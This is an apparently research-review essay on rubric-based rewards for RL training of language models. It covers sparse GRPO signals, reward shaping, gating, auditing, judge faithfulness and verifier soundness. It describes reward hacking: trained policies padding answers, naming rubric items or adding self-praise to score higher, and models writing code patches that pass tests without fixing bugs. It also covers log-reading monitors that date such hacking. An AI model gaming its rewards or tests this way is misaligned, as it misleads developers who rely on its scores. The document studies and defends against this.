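
With a success rate of p = 2% and eight answers per group, all eight fail in 0.98⁸, or about 85%, of groups, and those groups give GRPO no learning signal. Sampling sixteen answers lowers the figure to 72%. The 64 that *DeepSeekMath* used lower it to 27%, but require generating eight times as many answers. Prompts that are very hard for the policy therefore contribute little to training. So do very easy ones, since a policy that succeeds 98% of the time produces eight successes in 85% of groups.

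A rubric can rank eight failed attempts by how much each got right. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. They trained a small model to rewrite search queries so that a search engine would find passages containing the answer. The simplest reward was 1 if such a passage appeared near the top of the results and 0 otherwise. A graded version gave a higher reward when there were more such passages or they ranked higher, and the full reward added a judge's score on four criteria that specialists helped define.

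| Reward | Groups with any spread | Answer in top 3 | Answer in top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original query, no training) | – | 71.9% | 83.3% |
| Hit or miss | 6.5% | 68.0% | 80.8% |
| Graded search result | 41.4% | 71.9% | 82.0% |
| Graded search result plus rubric | 44–45% | 73.6–74.0% | 83.9% |

With the hit-or-miss reward, nearly all groups were wasted because their rewards did not vary, and the trained rewriter did worse than leaving queries alone. The graded reward varied within six times as many groups, but the resulting rewriter only matched the untouched queries in the top three and did worse in the top ten. Adding the rubric barely changed this variation, yet it produced the only clear improvement. Partial credit can therefore restart learning, but whether the policy learns anything useful depends on the criteria. Two judges that had no part in training and were not shown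 the rubric also preferred the answers produced with the rubric-trained rewriter.

The format of each verdict also matters. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared true-or-false verdicts on each criterion with ratings from 0 to 10. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings and produced better policies in 10 of 16 comparisons, including 7 of the 8 with the stronger of two training judges. Most of the gains were small. With the stronger judge, ratings were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in every setting, measured against a panel of larger models. They were more repeatable in seven of the eight settings, so their extra spread was probably not just noise. Evidently, a slightly less accurate signal can train a better policy if it separates more answers.

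In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared partial credit with RLVR on the same questions about images. Their rubrics covered perception and reasoning steps as well as final answers, and programs checked about 61% of the criteria. Averaged over 15 benchmarks, rubric training beat RLVR by 0.8 to 1.7 points, depending on the training data. The team also found near-ties, a subtler version of the tie problem. On a task such as transcribing text, an answer with one mistake and an answer with ten may both score above 0.9, so the team stretched each criterion's scores across a wider range within the group. Unlike naive rescaling, their rule prevents a group of failures from being stretched up to full credit.

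Extra criteria also seem to help in medical training. In an ablation by Gunjal and colleagues, training with only the "essential" criteria gave a HealthBench score of 34.9%, compared with 37.2% for the full rubric.

### Partial credit that leaves the goal unchanged

Partial credit changes what training rewards, and reinforcement learning has a classic result on when that is harmless. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to add rewards for progress without changing which policy is best. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a number for each state that estimates how close it is to the goal. Each step from state s to the next state s′ then earns a bonus of

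γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount on future reward. Take γ = 1 and add the bonuses over a whole episode of T steps:

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The intermediate potentials cancel in the sum. If the final state has potential 0, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's expected score therefore shifts by the same constant, so their ranking doesn't change. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that this holds even if the potential is a bad estimate or changes during training.

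For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far. Suppose the potential rises by 0.4 when an answer tells the user to call an ambulance. The answer receives 0.4 at that word and loses it at the end. The algorithm can use the bonus to locate progress, but mentioning the ambulance doesn't raise the total reward. Under a rubric reward, the answer keeps its points, so the theorem doesn't apply. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) likewise observes that a milestone bonus may change which course of action scores highest, even if an agent can collect it only once.

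It is unclear whether rubric rewards can be rebuilt in this form. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves the theorem for a task where a rubric grades the final result, but its experiments set the potential to zero and reward only the final result. GRPO presents a deeper obstacle. If it uses one total reward per answer, shaping adds the same constant to all eight answers to a prompt, so eight tied failures remain tied. Any partial credit that breaks the tie must change the order of some answers, which the theorem rules out. Step-by-step rewards can avoid this problem, but *TACO* (2026), which uses shaping to train models that call tools, warns that GRPO's normalization turns the exact guarantee into an approximate argument.

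Partial credit without the guarantee isn't necessarily harmful. The theorem's converse is roughly that any other form of bonus will change the best policy in at least one environment. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that people sometimes misread this as requiring all useful bonuses to take the potential form. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular rubric trains a policy toward the wrong behavior.

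### What a weighted sum lets a policy trade away

One of the rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues print shows how partial credit can reward a dangerous answer. The case is a man with severe acidosis, and the safe dose is about 150 mEq. The model that wrote the rubric gave 5 points each for the dosing formula and the safe dose, 4 for explaining why to correct only part of the deficit, 3 for using the patient's data, 3 for detailed calculation steps, 2 for interpreting the base deficit, and −1 for ignoring the risk of overcorrection. An answer that includes the formula, the data and the interpretation but recommends the full 780 mEq with no warning would score 5 + 3 + 2 − 1 = 9. A short answer that gives the safe dose and explains the caution would also score 9. Under the weights that Gunjal and colleagues set by hand for training, the safe answer scores 0.49 and the dangerous one 0.38, so the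 dangerous answer still gets over three quarters of the safe one's reward.

Graded verdicts can also make a criterion's weight a poor guide to its effect on the reward. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that the gap between a judge's scores for met and unmet may differ from one criterion to another. If two criteria have equal weights, but the judge scores one 0.9 when met and 0.1 when unmet, and the other 0.6 and 0.5, then meeting the first raises the reward eight times as much as meeting the second.

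*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that a policy exploits such trades. The study trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts with GRPO for 300 steps and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each prompt, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. With a weighted-sum reward, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 and appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case.

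The paper attributes the result to some criteria being easier to meet than others. Under a sum, each criterion earns a fixed share of the reward however hard it is to meet. A reminder to drink water may earn as much as the right decision about urgency, and the policy can already write reminders. Tests on 300 cases before training were consistent with this explanation. Naming an extra item from the rubric without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

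### Gates and vetoes

The obvious fix is to stop minor merits from offsetting serious faults. ProRubric, the design in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care.

Grouping changes which improvements raise the expected reward most. Suppose the policy meets three criteria independently with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Under a sum with equal weights, the same small increase in any of these probabilities raises the expected reward by the same amount. Under grouping, the gain is proportional to the probability that the other two criteria are met. That probability is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for either easy criterion and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the hard one, so improving the hard criterion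 raises the expected reward nine times as much.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this against several alternatives, with three training runs each.

| Reward in medical training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
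| Groups with failure clauses (ProRubric) | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Groups with partial credit inside each | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| All criteria in one group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One overall rating from the full rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shortening the answers and changing the weights recovered almost nothing. This is good evidence that summing the criteria is itself harmful. It is weaker evidence for strict gates, because partial credit within groups and a single overall rating worked equally well. The result for the single rating also helps explain why Gunjal and colleagues got their best scores with one.

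The repair works less well in other domains. In science, where criteria require real derivations, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, and rewriting them into groups recovered 7.5. In creative writing, the weighted sum did no damage, and appropriateness rose by 16 points. A language model, not a clinician, scored appropriateness throughout. However, two judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers to those of the model trained on a weighted sum.

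Some methods use a harsher gate, a veto that cancels the whole reward. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the reward by the verdicts on a set of constraints against known tricks, so breaking any one constraint makes it zero. Yu and colleagues set the reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Their comparison with RLVR changes the criteria, the rescaling and the gate together, so it can't show how much the gate contributed.

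Gates and vetoes undo some of the improvement that rubrics bring in noise and partial credit. Suppose an answer deserves 0.8, and a judge wrongly reports a violation 5% of the time on each of five vetoes. If those errors are independent, the answer scores zero in 23% of gradings, and its reward has a standard deviation of 0.33, compared with 0.095 for the average of ten independent verdicts. Ties also return. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that, with all criteria in one group, about two thirds of the sets of answers had identical rewards within the set.

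Softer designs are meant to keep some spread in the rewards. Bansal and colleagues' graded search reward uses multiplicative gates that never fall below 0.4 and 0.5. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) represents a rubric as a dependency graph and reduces credit for a criterion when the answer has failed one of its prerequisites. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) compare answers in pairs on one criterion at a time and use each answer's share of wins as its reward. This produces different rewards even when every answer would get the same absolute verdict, though a weighted sum still combines the criteria.

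Even with the best-performing gates, medical answers scored well below the untrained model's on appropriateness. ProRubric adds up its groups, so extra material can still earn reward, and answers trained with it grew from about 3,000 characters to 9,800. In a repeat of the experiment, appropriateness under the weighted sum fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps and ended at 23.8. Under ProRubric, it was still 50.3 at step 50 but ended at 35.3.

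## What can be inspected in a rubric reward

For each answer scored with a rubric, a person can read the criteria, their weights, the judge's verdict on each criterion and often the judge's reason. A learned reward model gives only a number, with no record of where it came from. In their comparison of verdict formats, Zhang and colleagues called the judge once per criterion and asked for a short explanation followed by true or false. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Voices, One Reward*, call a rubric score auditable because every part of it belongs to a named criterion.

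### Tracing a reward to its source

Suppose an auditor of the chest-pain example notices that answer D has the group's highest reward, 11/12, although it never tells the user to call an ambulance now. The record shows that D earned 5 + 3 + 2 + 1 points, with the 5 coming from the ambulance criterion. The judge gave the reason "The answer recommends emergency help", but D says only "if it gets worse, consider emergency help". Correcting the verdict lowers D's reward to 6/12. The auditor can then search the log for other answers that earned the same five points with the same phrase.

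GRPO compares the answers in a group, so the auditor needs the records of the whole group. The wrong verdict on D also lowered A's advantage, and the auditor could not find the reason in A's record alone.

A grader can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a bad answer because the rubric is wrong. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) had language models write rubrics for questions that the supplied documents couldn't settle. One question asked for a single probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, though the documents reported no prevention trials. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the documents support no figure scored 36. One criterion gives 20 points for stating 0.0% on the grounds that no trial exists, which confuses missing evidence with evidence of no effect. Two others together give 30 points for a single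 figure without hedging, and under a grading note, an answer that declines to give a figure gets none of the 30. A developer can find these faults by reading the criteria, whereas a learned reward model would have provided only the two scores.

### Criteria that nobody wrote

The log doesn't show when a criterion is missing. Answer A, for example, could add the aspirin overdose without losing a point, and its record would stay the same. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a simpler case, in which a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that puts Paris in Asia therefore gets full marks. Fu and colleagues print a rubric for a request to analyse every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange. It rewards listing them all but has no criterion for admitting that one reply can't cover them. To find such gaps, an auditor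 has to read the answers and know the subject well enough to see which criteria are missing.

Developers can look for gaps before training by asking a model for a bad answer that passes every criterion. Yang and colleagues built this into a loop of up to seven rounds. An attacker model writes an answer with a deliberate defect, the rubric's judge confirms that it gets full marks, and another model confirms that the defect is real and serious. A repair model then revises the rubric so that the answer loses marks. Averaged over nine test sets, accuracy at picking the better of two answers rose from 70.1% with the original rubrics to 77.1% with the repaired ones. On one group of tests, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so the gain came mostly from better criteria. The gain also depended on writing out the bad answer in full, since accuracy reached only 71.7% when the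 attacker merely described possible defects.

In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) give the model that lists a bad answer's faults the task and the answer but not the rubric, so that the existing criteria can't narrow its search. They repeat this with answers meant to satisfy every criterion, to find out what a good answer would still need. They also delete criteria that an evasive answer could meet, and those that a weaker model's answers meet clearly more often than a stronger model's.

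To measure how often such attacks succeed, Qin and colleagues gave each question a certificate, a fixed statement of what an honest answer must and must not claim. An attack succeeded if the answer violated the certificate and still scored at least as well as an honest one. Over 150 questions, attacks succeeded against 8% to 26% of the rubrics, depending on which of eleven models wrote them. On 45 harder questions, attacks succeeded against 36% of the best model's rubrics but none of the rubrics written to match the certificates, so the tasks themselves didn't cause the failures. Even when Qin and colleagues told three of the models to reward faithful use of the evidence, attacks succeeded against 22% to 49% of their rubrics.

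These rates depend heavily on which model checks the certificate. Given the same 45 attacks, three checking models counted 15, 34 and 30 successes. A weak answer that passes gives the developer a concrete case to examine. Failing to find such an answer is much less informative, because it shows only that one attacker failed, and a policy in training makes far more attempts.

### Whether the judge's reasons are the real ones

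A judge's stated reason may have little to do with its verdict. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, gave six language models pairs of answers with invented labels, then swapped the labels. On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku chose the first piece 71 percentage points more often when it was dated 2025 and the other 1950 than when the dates were swapped. Its reasons never mentioned the date. GPT-4o shifted by 30 points on factual questions and never mentioned the date either. Two other models often mentioned the date on the factual questions but still shifted by 37 and 32 points. Reading the reasons would have missed most of this bias.

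Explicit criteria don't solve the problem and may make it worse. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) padded one of two summaries with redundant text and asked five small open models which summary was better. Without set criteria, 30% to 55% of the explanations echoed the padding, for example by praising the extra words as detail. When the judge had four criteria to reason through, 48% to 70% did. The share fell to between 15% and 26% when the judge had to write notes on each criterion, with quotations, and then score from those notes alone.

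Both studies had judges compare two answers, mostly with small or older models, so their figures may not apply to a strong judge that marks one criterion at a time. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) comes closer to that case. It kept the conversation and criterion fixed but reversed the evidence in the answer, which should have reversed the verdict. With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, the verdict reversed in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numerical rating scale instead, and all seven judges it tested departed to some degree from the rubric's meaning.

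Even when a judge's stated reason is unfaithful, an auditor can check the verdict against the answer. Quotations make this faster. Chen and colleagues describe a system called RULERS that requires the judge to cite evidence for every scoring decision. If the judge had to quote the words that earned D its five points, the auditor would immediately see "if it gets worse". But without a faithful reason, the auditor lacks a reliable account of why the judge erred, and therefore a way to predict which answers it will misjudge next.

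### Too many verdicts to read

One pass over Gunjal and colleagues' medical prompts, with 16 answers per prompt and 7 to 20 criteria per rubric, would produce between 2.2 and 6.4 million verdicts. One person spending 30 seconds on each would need 9 to 27 working years to read them. Wang and colleagues call dense human feedback across a whole training run infeasible, and instead checked answers from 24 sampled steps by hand.

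Reading a random sample of answers usually catches common faults but often misses new ones. If a trick appears in 20% of answers, a sample of ten will include an example 89% of the time. If it appears in 1%, a sample of ten will include one less than 10% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing one requires about 300 answers. A trick is rarest when it first starts to earn reward, which is also when catching it would save the most training. Reading the highest-scoring answers first should improve the odds of finding it.

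The alternative is to have another model do the reading, but it also makes errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested frontier models on individual criteria for research and coding tasks and found substantial noise in their verdicts. Majority voting helped consistently, but each additional vote helped less.

### An agent that reads training logs

Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent that reads training logs and estimates when reward hacking began. It is given the training step, prompt, answer, rubric and total score, but no individual verdicts. The agent compares early and late answers, proposes a trick that might explain the difference, and measures how common the trick is at various steps. It then narrows its search to the steps where the trick starts to spread.

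The team could date the onset of exploitation because it had planted a bias in the judge, such as a bonus for self-praise, and logged the score with and without the bonus. The onset is the first step at which both the average gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring answers that contain the trick pass their thresholds. The team tried 12 pairs of thresholds, took the most common result as the reference date and treated the full range of results as a window. With a bonus of 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means a fifth of all answers earned the bonus. The date therefore marks when the trick became common, and quality may not have fallen by then.

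They compared the agent with Claude Code, a general coding agent run on several models, and with a simpler monitor that read the policy's reasoning and answers at 16 fixed steps.

| Detector | Runs detected | Total error in steps | Total error outside the window | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-reading agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 120 | 11 | $0.05 |
| Log-reading agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 6 of 6 | 167 | 20 | – |
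| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 198 | 80 | $0.06 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 6 | 269 | 86 | $1.54 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 6 of 6 | 274 | 224 | $1.56 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 6 of 6 | 420 | 329 | $0.46 |
| Fixed-step monitor | 3 of 6 | 217 | 172 | $0.003 |

The best version of the agent was off by 20 steps on average when estimating where hacking began. Most of that error came from one run in which the trick spread slowly and the window was 142 steps wide. In the other five runs, where hacking began anywhere from step 68 to step 478, it was off by 4 to 16 steps. The same model did worse inside Claude Code, so the search procedure accounts for part of the accuracy. The fixed-step monitor detected no hacking in any of the three medical runs, and a version that was also given the scores still missed it in three of the six runs.

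Wang and colleagues report no false-alarm rate. All six test runs contained hacking, and the team excluded the two runs in which none appeared. Including those two would have provided little evidence, since a detector that raises false alarms on three quarters of clean runs would still have a one-in-sixteen chance of raising none on two. The agent also examined finished runs, where it could compare early answers with late ones. During training, it would have to recognise a trick before the most blatant examples existed.

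Dating the onset accurately didn't guarantee a correct diagnosis. In one medical run, the planted bias favoured closing phrases such as "feel free to ask". The agent dated the onset to within five steps and cited the phrase as evidence, but labelled the trick "length inflation". A developer who acted on that label might have penalised long answers and left the bonus for closing phrases in place.

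People who know what to look for may notice a planted habit before the reference date. The study's authors read high-scoring answers without knowing which stage of training they came from. In both self-praise runs, they found self-praise in at least 90% of the answers from 10 to 30 steps before the window.

Because the agent never saw individual verdicts, its accuracy is poor evidence that a criterion-by-criterion record is useful. The agent could have read much the same log if a learned reward model had supplied the scores. A detector with access to the verdicts could also check for a criterion whose pass rate jumps without a matching change in the answers. In the chest-pain case, the ambulance criterion's pass rate might climb while the share of answers containing "call an ambulance" stayed flat.

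### What a verifier leaves to inspect

A test suite can be inspected in much the same way as a rubric. A person can read the tests and trace a failure to a particular input and output, but the results don't cover inputs nobody thought to test. Unlike applying a rubric, running a test involves no judgment about what the answer means. Anyone can rerun the suite and see how each result arose, so an auditor can concentrate on the tests and skip most of the results.

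A proof checker gives a less informative reward than a rubric, only 1 or 0, but it requires far less inspection. People can examine its small kernel once, and the guarantee then covers every proof the policy writes in every run. They still have to check that each formal statement encodes the intended problem, so 20,000 problems require reading 20,000 statements. With a rubric reward for 20,000 prompts, they have to read 20,000 rubrics and also sample from millions of verdicts, with no guarantee for the verdicts nobody reads.

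## Whether a criterion check is sound

Complexity theorists have a name for a guarantee that also covers the verdicts nobody reads. They call it soundness, and it is half of the definition of an interactive proof, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985. An interactive proof has two parties. The prover wants to convince the verifier that a statement is true, has unlimited computing power and may lie. The verifier is honest but has limited time. The proof system is sound with error ε if, for every false statement and every prover,

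probability that the verifier accepts ≤ ε

The other half, completeness, requires that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement.

This definition is demanding because the limit must hold for every prover, including one who knows the procedure and picks the message most likely to fool it. In rubric training, the policy is the prover, the judge is the verifier, and the statement is "this answer meets the criterion". A sound check would credit an answer that doesn't meet the criterion with probability at most ε, whatever the answer said and however long the policy had trained on the judge's verdicts.

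### Why repetition works for proofs but not for judges

Suppose someone tells a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours. The friend hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they changed places. If the colours differ, the claimant can always answer correctly. If the colours are the same, the claimant can only guess, and is right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. No strategy improves those odds, because each coin toss is independent of everything the claimant has done so far.

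Asking a judge twenty times has no such effect. Let q(y) be the probability that the judge credits answer y for a criterion it doesn't meet. If the answer must win credit on all n calls, the rate of wrong credit over a set of failing answers is

average of q(y)ⁿ

Suppose two judges each wrongly credit half of all failing answers, and an answer passes only if all twenty calls to a judge credit it. An erratic judge has a probability q = 0.5 of crediting any failing answer on each call, so the twenty calls reduce its error to about one in a million. A consistent judge credits the same half of the answers on every call, so q is 1 or 0 for each answer and the error stays at one half. Real judges are closer to the consistent one, since they repeat their own verdicts nearly every time.

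Training makes this worse because the policy gets more reward by shifting toward answers with q = 1, where the judge is always wrong. An average error rate measured on a fixed set of answers therefore puts no limit on the error rate for answers the policy writes later. Using several different judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes, and they often make the same ones.

### Gaps in ordinary verifiers

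The verifiers in RLVR also fall short of the ideal. Answer matchers err mostly by rejecting right answers, which is a failure of completeness. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 correct answers without changing their mathematical meaning, and four widely used matchers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. In one configuration, 93.0% of the failures came from whitespace and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer.

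One of the four matchers had a soundness gap. It treats numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%, so it rejected every off-by-one answer when the correct value was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the correct value was 10,000 or more. Repeating the check doesn't change the result, so 10,001 always passes in place of 10,000.

Test suites can accept wrong solutions and reject correct ones. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches that would pass the tests of 49 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified without solving them. On 22.4% of the tasks, at least one patch passed although it behaved differently from the reference fix. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the attacker, the figure rose to 57.8%. The tests were the same both times, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests.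 Not every difference in behavior is a fault, and the stronger attacker's patches differed on an input described in the bug report in only 21.8% of tasks. Rajan also cites an OpenAI audit of the same benchmark, which found that the tests for at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks rejected correct solutions.

A weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time, so its errors don't average out over training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) examined 2,821 programs that earned reward from a small set of tests but failed a much larger one, and found that 47.6% were actually wrong. Yet after 400 steps, a small model trained on the smaller set finished only 0.20 points behind one trained on the larger set, so an unsound check doesn't always do much damage.

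Proof checkers come closest to the definition, but only for the formal statement they are given. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automated checks on about 10,000 problem statements from five Lean benchmarks and their variants. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases they produced mechanical evidence of a defect, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem. Some faults come from Lean's conventions. For example, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a statement that looks right can mean something else. One theorem had contradictory assumptions, which imply any conclusion, so a trivial proof was enough.

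The kernel's results for those statements were correct, but the software around it can also fail. Before version 4.20.0, Lean had a bug that could make a proof look finished when the kernel had not properly checked it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues trace at least three published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to prove theorems, to this bug.

Barring bugs and tampering, each of these programs is sound for a narrow claim, such as that the final number matches the answer key or that the formal statement has a valid proof. Developers can then bring that claim closer to the one they care about by adding tests or correcting the formal statement.

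A rubric criterion is already a narrow claim, and the judge may be wrong even about that. Credit shows only that this particular judge gave it, and the only way to find out which answers will receive credit is to run the judge on them. Rubric rewards therefore lose even the limited soundness that many RLVR rewards had.

### Judges' error rates on fixed answers

Mahmoud and colleagues tested seven candidate judges on the kind of answers they would grade at the start of training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before any rubric training, answered 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. Each judge marked every criterion, and the team compared its verdicts with the majority vote of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. In the table, FP is the percentage of false positives and FN the percentage of false negatives.

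| Judge | Agreement, medical | Agreement, science | FP, medical | FP, science | FN, medical | FN, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 90.4% | 7.7 | 8.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4% | 84.8% | 7.7 | 13.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
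| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The soundness of a criterion check depends on how often it credits unmet criteria. Agreement, false positives and false negatives add up to 100% in each domain, apart from rounding, so the error figures are shares of all verdicts. Converting the false positives to a share of unmet criteria requires knowing how many criteria the answers failed to meet. Strong judges gave the untrained model roughly 25% to 30% of the available weight, so a rough conversion can assume that 70% of criteria were unmet. On that assumption, GPT-4o-mini credited 15% of unmet medical criteria (10.3/70) and 28% of unmet science criteria. GPT-5 credited about 6% in both domains, and Qwen3-30B-A3B credited 53% of unmet medical criteria.

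The conversion also complicates the claim that rubric judges fail mostly by accepting, for which Gupta and Joshi cite the GPT-4o-mini figures. In the medical domain, GPT-4o-mini wrongly rejected 23% (6.8/30) of the criteria that answers met and wrongly credited 15% of those they didn't. Wrong credits were still more numerous because more criteria were unmet than met. For GPT-4o-mini in science and Qwen3-30B-A3B in both domains, the claim holds by both count and rate.

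Agreement with a panel of models may also overstate accuracy. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per domain, using macro-F1, which weights met and unmet criteria equally. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. GPT-4o-mini trails GPT-OSS-120B by 4 to 6 points when judged against experts and by 9 to 16 points when judged against the panel. The comparison is loose because the two measures use different scales and different answers, but strong models may agree with each other partly because they share habits that experts don't have.

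Disputed criteria are much harder to judge. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,486 verdicts on whether answers followed instructions, and discarded every criterion on which four judges agreed at once. It classed a criterion as easy if the judges agreed after looking at it separately, and hard if they still disagreed and two further models had to settle it. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%, was 84.4% on the easy criteria and 56.0% on the hard ones. o3 scored highest on the hard set, at 84.8%, but it was one of the two models that settled the labels. People agreed with the labels on only 85% of a sample, so some apparent errors may be due to wrong labels.

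Code allows a cleaner check of a judge's accuracy because running a program can show whether a verdict is right. Rajan had a language model write new tests to block the wrong patches, and had a judge decide whether each test would block them. Running the tests could show whether 61 of the judge's positive verdicts were right, and 30 of those were wrong.

### Credit for nearly meeting a criterion

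To find out why judges wrongly credit criteria, Mahmoud and colleagues took 53,447 cases from four training runs. In each case, the training judge credited a criterion that all three panel members rejected. GPT-5.4 read the explanations from the judge and the panel, then described each failure in one sentence that left out the subject matter. Grouping these sentences produced three main types of failure. The examples below are invented and use the criteria from the chest-pain question.

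| Type of wrong credit | Share | Criterion | What the answer says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only part of a compound criterion met | 36.0% | Says to keep him seated and at rest | "He should avoid exertion." |
| Unstated content read in | 34.6% | Says that this may be a heart attack | "Doctors will want to check his heart." |
| Imprecise matching | 29.4% | Tells the user to call an ambulance now | "Consider emergency help." |

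The most common specific failure, at 32.9% of all cases, was that judges accepted an answer with only one of the two elements a criterion required. Better instructions probably wouldn't solve this, since the grading prompt already included an instruction to give credit only if an answer met every part.

The weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that the failures reflect limits of rubric judging in general rather than the weaknesses of one model. The proportions may be similar partly because the categories are broad enough to fit most mistakes and because models from one family described and sorted every case. A separate test, reported in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, offers some support for their inference. GPT-5.4,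 a member of the reference panel, marked a criterion about merging similar software tests as met even though some repetitive tests remained.

In all three types, an answer can cause the error by nearly meeting the criterion. These mistaken credits became more common as training with the weaker judge continued.

### Replies with no content

Some judges also credit replies with no substantive content, which closeness can't explain. In tests reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, judges compared such replies with a correct reference answer. On average, OpenAI's o1 wrongly accepted 6.0% of them and Llama-3-70B 80.6%, the lowest and highest rates among the judges. Larger judges weren't reliably safer. The tests show that a model can fail to apply a correct standard it has been given, but the rates may not carry over to rubric criteria, which these judges weren't marking.

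Retraining a judge on the known cases greatly reduces this error but doesn't eliminate it. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a new search against retrained judges still found text that produced wrong acceptances at rates of 8.75% to 31%. A simple program can at least reject blank replies before they reach the judge, including those that would earn points through a fault in the rubric, as in the chest-pain example.

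### Are smaller criteria easier to judge?

If a third of wrong credits involve a compound criterion that the response only partly meets, splitting such criteria seems an obvious remedy. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) has a rule that each criterion should test one thing. For example, it splits a criterion about George Washington into one that checks whether the response says he was the first US president and another that checks whether it says he served two terms.

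*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) tests the idea on coding agents. It replaces the question of whether an agent's work is correct with three narrower ones, about the requirements, the output format and signs of errors. Each question alone gave 75.2% to 76.4% accuracy, and averaging all three gave 78.3%. This favours using several criteria, but the gain may come from averaging, so the result doesn't establish that each narrow question is easier to judge than the broad one.

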